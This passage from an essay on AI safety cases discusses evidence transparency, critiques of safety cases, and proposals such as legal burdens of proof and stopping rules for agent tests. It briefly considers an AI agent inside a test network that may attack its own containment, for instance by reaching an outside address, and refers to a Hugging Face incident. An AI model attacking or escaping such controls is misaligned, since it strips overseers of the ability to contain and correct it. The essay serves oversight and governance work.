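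Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' statements about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that talk of auditing safety cases is premature. She wants developers and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge the investigators as well as the companies. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

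Feakins and colleagues report a related worry from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases distorts people's thinking and that developers should collect evidence instead. They reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. This is a fair answer to documents like the Nimrod safety case, but an author whose company has already set a launch date will still find it easier to argue that a model is safe than to write that nobody knows.

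In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) describes how engineers first draw a boundary around the system and specify the conditions in which it will operate. They usually consider intended use and leave out attack by an adversary. Long argues that applying these methods to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. Larkfield's table illustrates the difficulty, since the agent sits inside the boundary and may also attack the system.

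The disagreement is partly about which claim the developer wants to make. A safety case can already support the claim that staff can cut off an agent within a minute, because anyone with access can run a drill to check it. Neither existing tests nor the statistics above can establish that a highly capable model will not cause a rare catastrophe. A court or regulator that accepted the claim about catastrophe because the cut-off claim was well documented would repeat the mistake of the people who signed off the Nimrod safety case.

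Section 40 suggests a use for safety cases that does not depend on settling the science. Parliament required defendants to prove that they could not reasonably have done more, since they were the ones who had to consider the precautions in advance. A law could put the same burden on AI developers, and treat an honest "we cannot estimate this risk" as a reason to limit the test rather than proceed. The burden would then cover what Larkfield can prove, such as why it left a $2 million connection in place. A developer might have to give up a harmless and valuable project because it cannot prove a negative. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking for less proof when an agent has fewer abilities or works on a network with nothing valuable within reach.

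Larkfield can also attach a stopping rule to each assumption. For example, beside the claim that the network has no internet connection, it would write that staff will halt all tests if the agent receives a reply from any outside address, and name the person who can order the halt. An engineer who sees such a reply can then act without first deciding whether the whole safety case is wrong.
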